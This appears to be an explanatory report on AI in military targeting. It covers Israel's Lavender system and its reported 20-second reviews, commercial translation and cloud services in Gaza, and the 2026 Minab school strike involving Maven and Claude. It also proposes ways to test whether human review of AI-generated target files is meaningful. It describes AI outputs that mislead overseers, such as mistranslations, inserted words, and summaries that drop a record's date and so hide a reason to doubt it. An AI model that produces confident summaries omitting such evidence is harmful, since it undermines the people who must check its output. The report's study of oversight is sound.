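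Setting a minimum review time would take fewer people than it might seem. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, half an hour of review for each would take 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Even the 1,000 targets of the first day would have needed about 63 people, compared with the more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 targeting cell that Maven's supporters use as their benchmark. The claim that there's no time to check is therefore weak for a fixed building, though much stronger for a rocket launcher that will move in ten minutes. A minimum time also can't make officers pay attention, and they could spend the half-hour rereading the same misleading page.

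The most radical proposal is to let the model look only for reasons against a strike. Batista and Griffiths' results offer some support. People found the rule more than twice as often when given contradicting examples as when using the ordinary chatbot, although the statistical evidence for that difference is modest. This arrangement would also make the model's tendency to please users safer, because a model that overdoes a request for objections will produce too many, and most of them will only waste time.

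Too many objections can still do harm. If the model raises a possible clinic in every file, officers will soon stop reading the warnings and will miss the one about a real clinic. Invented objections could also lead an army to spare a real rocket store, and the rockets could then kill people on its own side. As with the tool that searches for civilians, a model's failure to find anything wouldn't prove that the building is safe to strike. The random numbers in the experiment worked better than the contradicting ones, which suggests that a model shouldn't choose all the evidence, even when it is told to disagree. An army could add a few randomly chosen documents about the area, although most would be irrelevant.

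### When a human decision is only nominal

Küsters and Conradie argue that people can have formal authority to veto every target but be unlikely to use it because of time pressure and incentives. Researchers who studied the Patriot accidents reached a similar conclusion. One of them, quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, wrote that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

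A useful test is whether the officer would have decided differently if the file had contained an error he could reasonably have discovered. To pass, he needs some information that doesn't come from the model, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse without damaging his career. He doesn't have to open every document. A careful officer who approves a strike because of an error nobody could have found has still made a real decision, though a badly informed one.

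An army can measure how much human review adds by slipping files with known errors into the queue, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them. If an officer approves 97 per cent of sound files and 95 per cent of the planted ones, his review adds almost nothing, but if he approves 95 per cent of the sound files and 20 per cent of the planted ones, it adds a great deal. The army needs both rates because an officer who rejected files at random would also catch some of the planted ones.

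Even without planted files, the number of files officers reject or correct limits how many faulty ones they could have caught. If 96 of 1,000 files are faulty and officers reject or correct only five, they caught at most five of the 96. A high approval rate isn't suspicious in itself, since officers should approve nearly everything if nearly every file is sound. But a commander needs evidence that the files are that good before he can take the rate as a good sign.

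*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Some are, such as whether the screen shows the date of a source, but a commander can still change how many files each officer gets, who reads the originals and whether anyone sees the model's summary first. If the catch rate on planted files falls from 80 to 40 per cent during a busy week, the commander can add reviewers or approve fewer targets until it recovers.

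## What did Israel's use of commercial AI in Gaza show?

The best-known account of human review shrinking almost to nothing comes from the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. An Israeli intelligence officer told journalists that he spent about 20 seconds on each target from a system called Lavender. The Israeli military developed Lavender itself, and it wasn't a chatbot, though people often cite it as a warning about chatbots in war.

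Public discussion tends to mix up three sets of technology. Lavender and a related system, the Gospel, are the Israeli military's own targeting tools. The military also bought storage, transcription, translation and language models from American companies. Its signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has been training an Arabic language model on intercepted conversations. Most of the evidence about air strikes concerns Lavender, but the purchased services are more relevant to whether commercial models are fit for targeting.

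### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender marks people as targets, while the Gospel marks buildings, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender learned from data about known militants which features they had in common, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by Unit 8200's commander describes a similar machine and gives examples of such features, including changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Anyone whose rating passed a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

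About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. For junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. One officer said he made this check in 20 seconds and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

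According to the officers, the army did measure Lavender's error rate on a random sample before relying on it so heavily. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent. A bigger weakness was that, according to one officer, they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, which added people with weaker evidence against them than those in the sample. Another source said the training data had included civil-defence workers, which made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians.

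At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, though the army did not strike everyone on it. According to the officers, many mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, which checking for a man's voice would not reveal. Two of them said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks.

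Lavender shows that a known error rate isn't enough to justify trusting a report, though it can be a good reason to. The officers knew that about one in ten targets was wrong and, by their own account, could have reduced that number by looking at the evidence. The duty to take precautions requires whatever checking is feasible. One officer defended the lack of checking by saying that there is no time in war to investigate every target. Doing 37,000 half-hour checks would take 18,500 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for about 230 analysts. A proper investigation would often take longer, but even a half-hour check could have caught some of the phones that had changed hands.

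### The military's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

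Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said earlier. In a 2023 lecture, which +972 Magazine obtained on video, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people make the final decisions. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said in December 2023 that it used AI to select many of its targets in real time. It also said the Gospel had helped it identify fighters quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

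There is therefore good evidence that Israel had a system for rating people. The evidence for 20-second reviews is weaker because it comes from anonymous officers, although they had worked with the system themselves. Their accounts are also not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the sweeping approval began at about the time this would have ended. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions more accurate, but that there is no indication of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

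If the officers' account is right, people can follow a machine's output almost automatically even when it is only a number, so replacing a language model with a purpose-built system wouldn't by itself ensure meaningful human review.

### Translation, storage and OpenAI's models

Evidence about commercial services comes mainly from a February 2025 Associated Press investigation, which reviewed internal company data and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI's AI services nearly 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

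That figure shows rapid growth, but not how much the military relied on these models for targeting. The starting level may have been very low. Over roughly the same period, the amount of data the military stored with Microsoft only doubled, to 13.6 petabytes. The company data also don't show which OpenAI models the military used.

An Israeli intelligence officer said that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. He could search the text for a conversation between two people, or for someone giving directions, and then compare the result with the army's own targeting systems to find a location. These tasks are much like the office tasks a language model could do in the find step of the warehouse example.

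Another officer described an error in machine translation. In Arabic, the word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube also means "payment". The machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person checking it missed the mistake, but the officer happened to be there and noticed. Otherwise, he said, people who had been talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

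Such an error matters more when an army listens to a whole population. Suppose 1,000 intercepted calls contain the word, and only 10 of them are about grenade launchers. A business might be very happy with a translator that got all 10 right and 99 per cent of the other 990. But that translator would still produce about 10 false references to launchers, so about half of the apparent launcher calls would be about money.

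The military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review every translated call used to identify a target. The "payment" case shows that this safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. The military says that AI tools produce "more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they have often helped to minimise civilian casualties. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the reserves, said that approving one air strike used to take up to 20 people a day or more, and that the military was now approving hundreds a week. He worried that some officers would be afraid to contradict the machine's output.

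It isn't clear whose software mistranslated the word. Unit 8200 has its own smaller language models for translating spoken Arabic into Hebrew, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, so the mistake may not have involved a commercial product. A narrow translation tool could also confuse two meanings of one word. The Associated Press notes a different problem with OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, which can insert words that nobody said, including violent ones, but the AP doesn't establish that the Israeli army used Whisper.

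The same officer found an error that had little to do with language models. The system treated students on an exam list as possible militants. The list, an Excel spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, named at least 1,000 students and appeared in several people's intelligence profiles. He said it was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files.

### Unit 8200's own language model

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Israeli military set up a team to explore what such models could do for intelligence. According to +972 Magazine, OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to the model or let it install the model on the unit's offline network. The team found that existing models could handle the formal Arabic of news and literature but not spoken dialects.

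Unit 8200 decided to train its own model. After the October attack, it brought in reservists who worked on language models at technology companies. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, which the unit had gathered partly through surveillance of Palestinians. Even a call in which someone says they are waiting outside a school was valuable, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare on the web. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. When +972 Magazine published its report in March 2025, it was unclear whether the unit had started using the model.

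This case provides some support for military-only models. A model trained on millions of real conversations may well understand a dialect better than a commercial one, and the army would know where the training data came from. But using those conversations raises a moral objection. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch pointed out that the army had taken personal information from people not suspected of any crime to train a tool that might later help cast suspicion on people. Training on local speech also doesn't stop a model from making things up. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said that such models often give answers that make no sense.

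Unit 8200's smaller models are a better guide to actual use, though mostly for arrests in the occupied West Bank. Sources said the army used them to find people who expressed anger at the occupation and to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read translated intelligence and choose suspects themselves. The sources were less worried about the models' accuracy than about the number of arrests they made possible, since a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone without trial. Perfectly accurate translation would make that problem worse, because the army would find more angry remarks.

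The military did not answer detailed questions about the project. It said that any use of such tools involves a rigorous process, led by professionals, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

### What Microsoft could and couldn't see

In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged that it had supplied AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war. It said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, according to The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. But Windows Report's *Microsoft releases statement amidst Israel Gaza situation* reports that Microsoft admitted it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or devices. Microsoft added that it does not supply militaries with surveillance or targeting software, which they usually build themselves or buy from defence companies.

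Finding no evidence means little unless the search would probably have found it. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Microsoft's services had contributed to targeting. If a review had a 90 per cent chance of detecting this, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. With only a 20 per cent chance of detection, it should fall only to about 44 per cent. Microsoft's situation is probably closer to the 20 per cent case, because an army can translate a phone call in Microsoft's cloud and use the result on its own computers.

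On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure. According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, officers could play back the calls of ordinary civilians, and three sources from the unit said the stored material had helped to prepare deadly air strikes. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct a formal review, and said its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through broad or mass surveillance of civilians.

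On 25 September Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including evidence of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. It disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service. Microsoft said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

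Microsoft's decision shows that a supplier can withdraw services from a military customer, though it withdrew only some of them. The Associated Press had counted at least 635 Israeli military subscriptions. Microsoft said it acted because of mass surveillance, so the decision does not show whether its AI had contributed to a strike. The company acted only after journalists had published accounts from Unit 8200 staff.

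Microsoft may not have known what Unit 8200 was translating, but it could see who the customer was, how much it was using and that a war was going on. Its data showed the nearly 200-fold rise in AI use, and the names of some subscriptions included "8200". About two weeks after the October attack, Microsoft received a support request from a Unit 8200 base to postpone maintenance because an interruption could affect "life-saving systems".

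### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon supply the Israeli military with AI and cloud services under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. When the Associated Press asked about this work in early 2025, Amazon declined to comment. Google said it was committed to developing AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security", but did not answer a question about whether it restricted the use of its AI in war. The AP's investigation gives no example of a strike to which either company's AI contributed, and has far less detail about their services than about Microsoft's.

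Emaan Haseem, a former Google engineer, said she had helped test a "sovereign cloud", a system so separate from the rest of Google's network that even Google could not access or track the data in it. She later learned from press reports that Google was building one for Israel. Google did not respond to specific questions about whether it had a contract to build one for the Israeli military.

A government has legitimate reasons to want such a system, such as keeping its secrets from a foreign company's staff. But Microsoft could at least see how much storage its customer was using. A supplier that can't see even that would have to rely almost entirely on the customer's word or on leaks to learn whether the customer was breaking its terms.

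### Ordinary services in a lethal process

In a hypothetical case, the Israeli army intercepts a call between two cousins in Gaza talking about money and stores it on a commercial server. Commercial software transcribes the call and translates it into Hebrew, and an officer finds the word "launcher" in the translation. He adds the call to one cousin's profile, the army's own system raises that man's rating, and another officer approves a strike on his house. The company that sold the translation service sees only a request to translate a short conversation, much like one a hospital or travel agent might send.

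A supplier can forbid targeting in its terms of service, but it has no reliable way to detect a breach. Refusing to deal with an army directly may also do little to prevent such use. OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for access, but the Israeli military later bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with the Israeli military and that its policies forbade using its products to harm people.

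The supplier's ignorance also makes the product less safe. A company that makes a targeting tool knows its purpose and can ask officers which mistakes they have found. If a translation company doesn't know that its software is helping to select targets, it may never hear about the two meanings of "payment", and it won't know that confusing them could kill someone. Jeffrey Ding attributes the Patriot failures to developers having too little contact with users, and his explanation fits this situation well.

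The objection is specific to general-purpose commercial products, because it would mostly disappear if the army bought a translator made for targeting. It applies to storage, search and ordinary translation software as well as language models.

Defenders can point out that the exam list was an Excel file, and few people would say that Microsoft had wronged those students by selling spreadsheet software. Armies also use commercial telephones, lorries and printers, and their makers can't keep track of every one. This is a reasonable reply for products that only hold or carry information. But a translation model produces new words, which may be wrong, and an officer may treat them as evidence. The objection is therefore more serious for translation and language models than for storage, although the public evidence from Gaza is stronger for storage.

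Demanding that suppliers read everything their customers upload would also be wrong, since hospitals, journalists and lawyers use the same services. A supplier could take less intrusive steps, such as requiring military customers to declare whether they use a service in targeting, publishing its error rates for spoken dialects, and asking questions when a customer's use suddenly rises during a war. The customer could lie, but it would then be clear that the customer had broken the agreement. Whether a supplier that takes none of these steps shares the blame for a strike is a separate question.

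### Has anyone linked a commercial language model to a particular strike?

None of these investigations identifies a strike that the Israeli military carried out because of a commercial language model's output. The officer who described the "payment" error said he had also seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translation, but the Associated Press names neither the strikes nor the software. The three Unit 8200 sources linked Azure to deadly air strikes, but they were referring to the phone calls stored on it. Lavender, the system with the most direct reported connection to strikes, was the army's own classifier.

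The Associated Press examined an Israeli air strike in November 2023 that hit a car carrying Hoda Hijazi, her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14, as they fled fighting in southern Lebanon. Only Hijazi survived. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had helped to pinpoint every target in the previous three years. He thought that in this case AI had probably identified a house, other intelligence could have placed a person there, and people had then decided to strike. He said the mistake could have happened at any stage. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake.

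The military denied using AI during the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Even if it had, nothing in the account suggests that the AI was a commercial language model. The officer was describing what had probably happened rather than reporting from a record of that strike.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that commercial models played no part. Sources told the Associated Press that it is very hard to tell when AI has caused an error, because officers combine its output with so much other intelligence. According to the NZ Herald, a former senior military official said reports to Israel's leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or AI systems. If the underlying files don't record this either, the army may be unable to tell whether a translation model contributed to a particular strike. To find out, investigators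 would need the original audio, the machine's translation and a record of which software produced it.

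## Did reliance on AI contribute to the Minab school strike?

Investigators have traced much more of what led to the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon began a full inquiry in March, and officials involved in it have told journalists it found that some staff relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System. But no public account has shown that a language model mistook the school for a military building.

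### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 but a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, says work on the walls and entrances appears to have finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong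 online presence*.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in a digital tool. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, nobody had linked that tool to the military's main target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

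The *New York Times* reported in June that targeting officials had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is puzzling, because the school's painted walls and football pitch had already been visible for some time by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported, in which case newer ones would have helped, but they may instead have lacked detail, or someone may have looked at a playground without recognising it.

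In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the IRGC's naval division high on its list. The Minab site entered Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials' account doesn't make clear whether an algorithm or a person recommended it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Centcom created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

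Two Tomahawk missiles then hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, counts three missiles. According to the analysis, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents after the first missile, and the second hit that room. The missiles hit where they were aimed. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound were the only places struck within five kilometres over three days.

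Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next to it. Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, 182 people in total, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

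### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

In September 2026, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from smaller decisions that added up rather than a single catastrophic one. They cited outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. It isn't clear why.

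The inquiry had been nearly complete for months by then. Hegseth's advisers still intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was continuing, and it doesn't appear to have published anything since. A House bill would require it to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete. Until the report comes out, the public has only the accounts of unnamed officials, who chose what to disclose and may have wanted to protect colleagues by blaming software.

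The government has also been slow to collect some of the evidence. Egypt Independent reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third and final phase of its damage assessment, a phase the agency almost always carries out.

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. This conclusion doesn't depend on what the AI did. According to Hindustan Times, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a second strike that day that killed 22 people in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined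 to comment on the report.

The finding on verification looks well supported. The building couldn't move, the signs of a school were visible in commercial satellite images, and the military had years to look. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Staff who assumed that Maven had checked the intelligence had a reason not to check it themselves, but they still had a duty to verify it.

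### Were people or software to blame?

Early reports mostly discounted AI as a cause. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* (2026) said officials had told the *New York Times* that AI was an "unlikely" cause. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to compile target lists. Albergotti added that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can.

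These accounts and Bloomberg's are compatible. Some people failed to correct the database, and others later relied on software to detect the error. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on the reliance on software because they took part in the inquiry and spoke six months later. But they didn't say that Maven had created the false classification, so they don't contradict Albergotti's account of where the error began.

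His claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is harder to accept. A web search could have found the school, but only if someone had given the software web access and told it to search. Newer models have also marked the school as a target when Vals AI gave them satellite photographs of it.

A CNN report from July complicates the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems had carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely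 unverified.

It isn't clear whether the warnings in the older databases also appeared in Maven, but the inquiry could settle this with a screenshot. If the warnings were on the commanders' screens, the commanders overruled the software rather than trusting it too much. If the warnings were only in the older databases, Maven's users may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was current. Both may have happened, since the staff who built the list and the commanders who approved it were different people.

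### What Palantir was responsible for

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that neither the data in Maven nor the task of spotting flaws in the intelligence was the company's responsibility, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. But they said that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

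Palantir's denial may therefore be accurate even if its product contributed to the strike, because a product can meet its specification while its users rely on it for something the specification doesn't include.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software doesn't check for outdated records, it will give no warnings and all ten will remain. Staff who think it catches 90 per cent of them will expect only about one to remain. This is an error of omission, and the staff could make it even if the software's output contained no false statements.

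Palantir might have been able to correct the misunderstanding. Several former senior military officials work for the company, including some who keep the software running in secure environments at Centcom's headquarters in Florida. There is also no public information on whether any of them knew what the staff expected.

### Bad data, haste and missing reviewers

The wrong entry in the database is the clearest cause. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. Every later step, including any legal review, started from that entry. Similar mistakes happened before AI. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

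Haste only partly explains the strike. The target list had existed for years, and repeated unhurried reviews had left the school on it, so a few more weeks would have helped only if someone had used them to take a fresh look at the site. With more time, though, commanders would have had less reason to set the warnings aside, and analysts might have gotten to the fixed sites. American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Centcom used it.

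Maven's speed may have made the problem worse. People involved in the inquiry said that in past conflicts staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that much of this work took several minutes in Maven. When a file takes hours to prepare, more people have a chance to question it, though there is no guarantee that anyone will.

The staff cuts weakened another check on targets. The Pentagon had built up civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Michigan Public (2026) reports that such teams help draw up no-strike lists, check that targets are military, and suggest smaller weapons. Hegseth cut their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team went from 10 to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of the posts.

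A review by such a team wasn't mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials said the team didn't review Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided to leave the team out of planning, so restoring the posts alone might have changed nothing. If each review took an hour, ten people could have checked 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would have needed about six months. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised questions about the school. A reviewer who searched for the address would probably have found the school, because it had a website, but one who only reread the database probably would not have.

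### What a language model could have added

The database entry had been wrong for about seven years before Palantir and Anthropic brought Claude to classified networks, so Claude didn't create the original error. The strike can also be explained without assuming that a model fabricated anything, because the false statement came from an official record and a model that quoted the record perfectly would have repeated it.

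Accounts conflict on whether Claude drew up target lists. Albergotti describes its job in Maven as scanning and summarising relevant documents, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

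Claude could still have made the old error harder to notice. Just Security warns that AI may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. Suppose the database entry labels the site "IRGC naval facility" and is dated ten years ago, and a model writes, "The site is an IRGC naval facility adjoining the main base." The sentence matches its source but omits the date, which was the best reason to doubt the label. A simple program that copied the label to a map without the date would do the same damage, so this objection is only partly specific to language models. The prose might make it worse, because a reader may assume that whoever wrote a full sentence about the site had considered the evidence.

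A model could also have overlooked contrary evidence, such as the analyst's 2019 note. But if the tool that held the note wasn't connected to Maven either, Claude could not have found it. The most direct remedy may have been a narrow tool, the computer-vision check that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally send a site for this check when they notice something odd, but nobody seems to know whether anyone asked for it at Minab.

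### Palantir's new tool for checking intelligence again

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. It isn't clear from the public description whether they use a language model.

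Defenders can fairly take this as support, because using software to look for reasons not to strike makes precautions better. It could also take little staff time. If 10 of 1,000 records were stale, and the tool caught nine of them but wrongly flagged 50 sound ones, staff would have 59 records to examine. At half an hour each, that would take about 30 hours, or one day for four people.

Critics can point out that Palantir built the functions within months, which suggests it could have built them before the war if the Pentagon had asked. Instead, the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day while some staff wrongly believed it already did this job. The new functions bring that belief closer to the truth, but they may also encourage people to check even less.

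The phrase "some anomalies" gives no count of the stale records the tool missed. The Pentagon could run the tool on the database as it stood on 27 February and check whether it flags the school and how many other sites it flags. Minab alone would be a poor test because Palantir's engineers knew about it when they built the tool. The test would also need other sites that changed from military to civilian use, preferably ones the engineers had never seen. CNN's sources say commanders set warnings aside in February, and even a tool that passed the test would not prevent a strike if commanders did the same with its warnings.

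### Records that would settle Claude's part

Investigators would need the history of the Minab entry in Maven, including every request that mentioned the site, the documents the software retrieved, Claude's exact answers, and the version of Claude that wrote them. They would also need to know whether Claude's text affected the site's place in the ranking.

| What the records show | What it would mean |
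|---|---|
| Claude never processed anything about the site | The language model played no direct part |
| Claude repeated the old classification without its date | It passed on the error and hid a reason for doubt |
| Claude had a document that mentioned the school and left it out | It withheld evidence that might have stopped the strike |
| Claude mentioned the school or questioned the record's age | Staff had a warning from the model and went ahead |

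Anthropic probably can't determine alone whether reliance on AI contributed to the strike, since its chief executive has said he doesn't know what role Claude played. The old requests and answers may still exist despite the Pentagon's order to remove Claude, but investigators would need the same version of the model and the same documents to rerun the requests. Running each request several times would be better than running it once, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

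A misleading summary would also have contributed to the strike only if someone used it. The investigators would have to find out who opened it, how long they spent on it, and whether they looked at a recent photograph before approving the strike.

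## Why did AI developers begin to permit military use?

Claude could be part of Maven on the day of the Minab strike only because Anthropic had begun making exceptions to its rules in June 2024. At the start of that year, the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all restricted military use of their AI. By July 2025, three of them, along with xAI, had Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies mostly explained the change as a way to defend democracy and said little about whether their models had become more accurate.

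### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy banned users from harming themselves or others, for instance by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. OpenAI didn't announce the deletion. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025) describes the update only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

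When journalists asked, OpenAI gave another reason. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it hadn't been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects. This explains why OpenAI wanted an exception for cybersecurity, but not why it deleted the whole ban.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a rule that covered only weapons might let OpenAI support military operations in other ways. She thought it would be disingenuous to help with warfighting while claiming no part in the use of weapons. A model that drafts the warehouse file would be giving this kind of help. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the new wording stressed legality over safety. She warned that fabrication and bias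 in language models would probably increase civilian casualties.

In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) gave a broader justification, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that, with safeguards, the technology could protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent wars. OpenAI kept its ban on using the technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. The possible projects it listed were mild ones, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm.

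By July 2026 OpenAI had gone much further, adopting new principles under which targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed" but need closer review. OpenAI attributes this shift to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's earlier policy banned businesses from using Claude to track or target people covertly, and the ban covered "battlefield management applications". Anthropic said in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that a rewritten policy, effective 6 June 2024, was meant to clarify what it did and didn't allow. The new *Usage Policy* (2024) kept the ban on battlefield management and prohibited producing or designing weapons, but it let Anthropic agree different terms with certain governments if the company judged the safeguards adequate.

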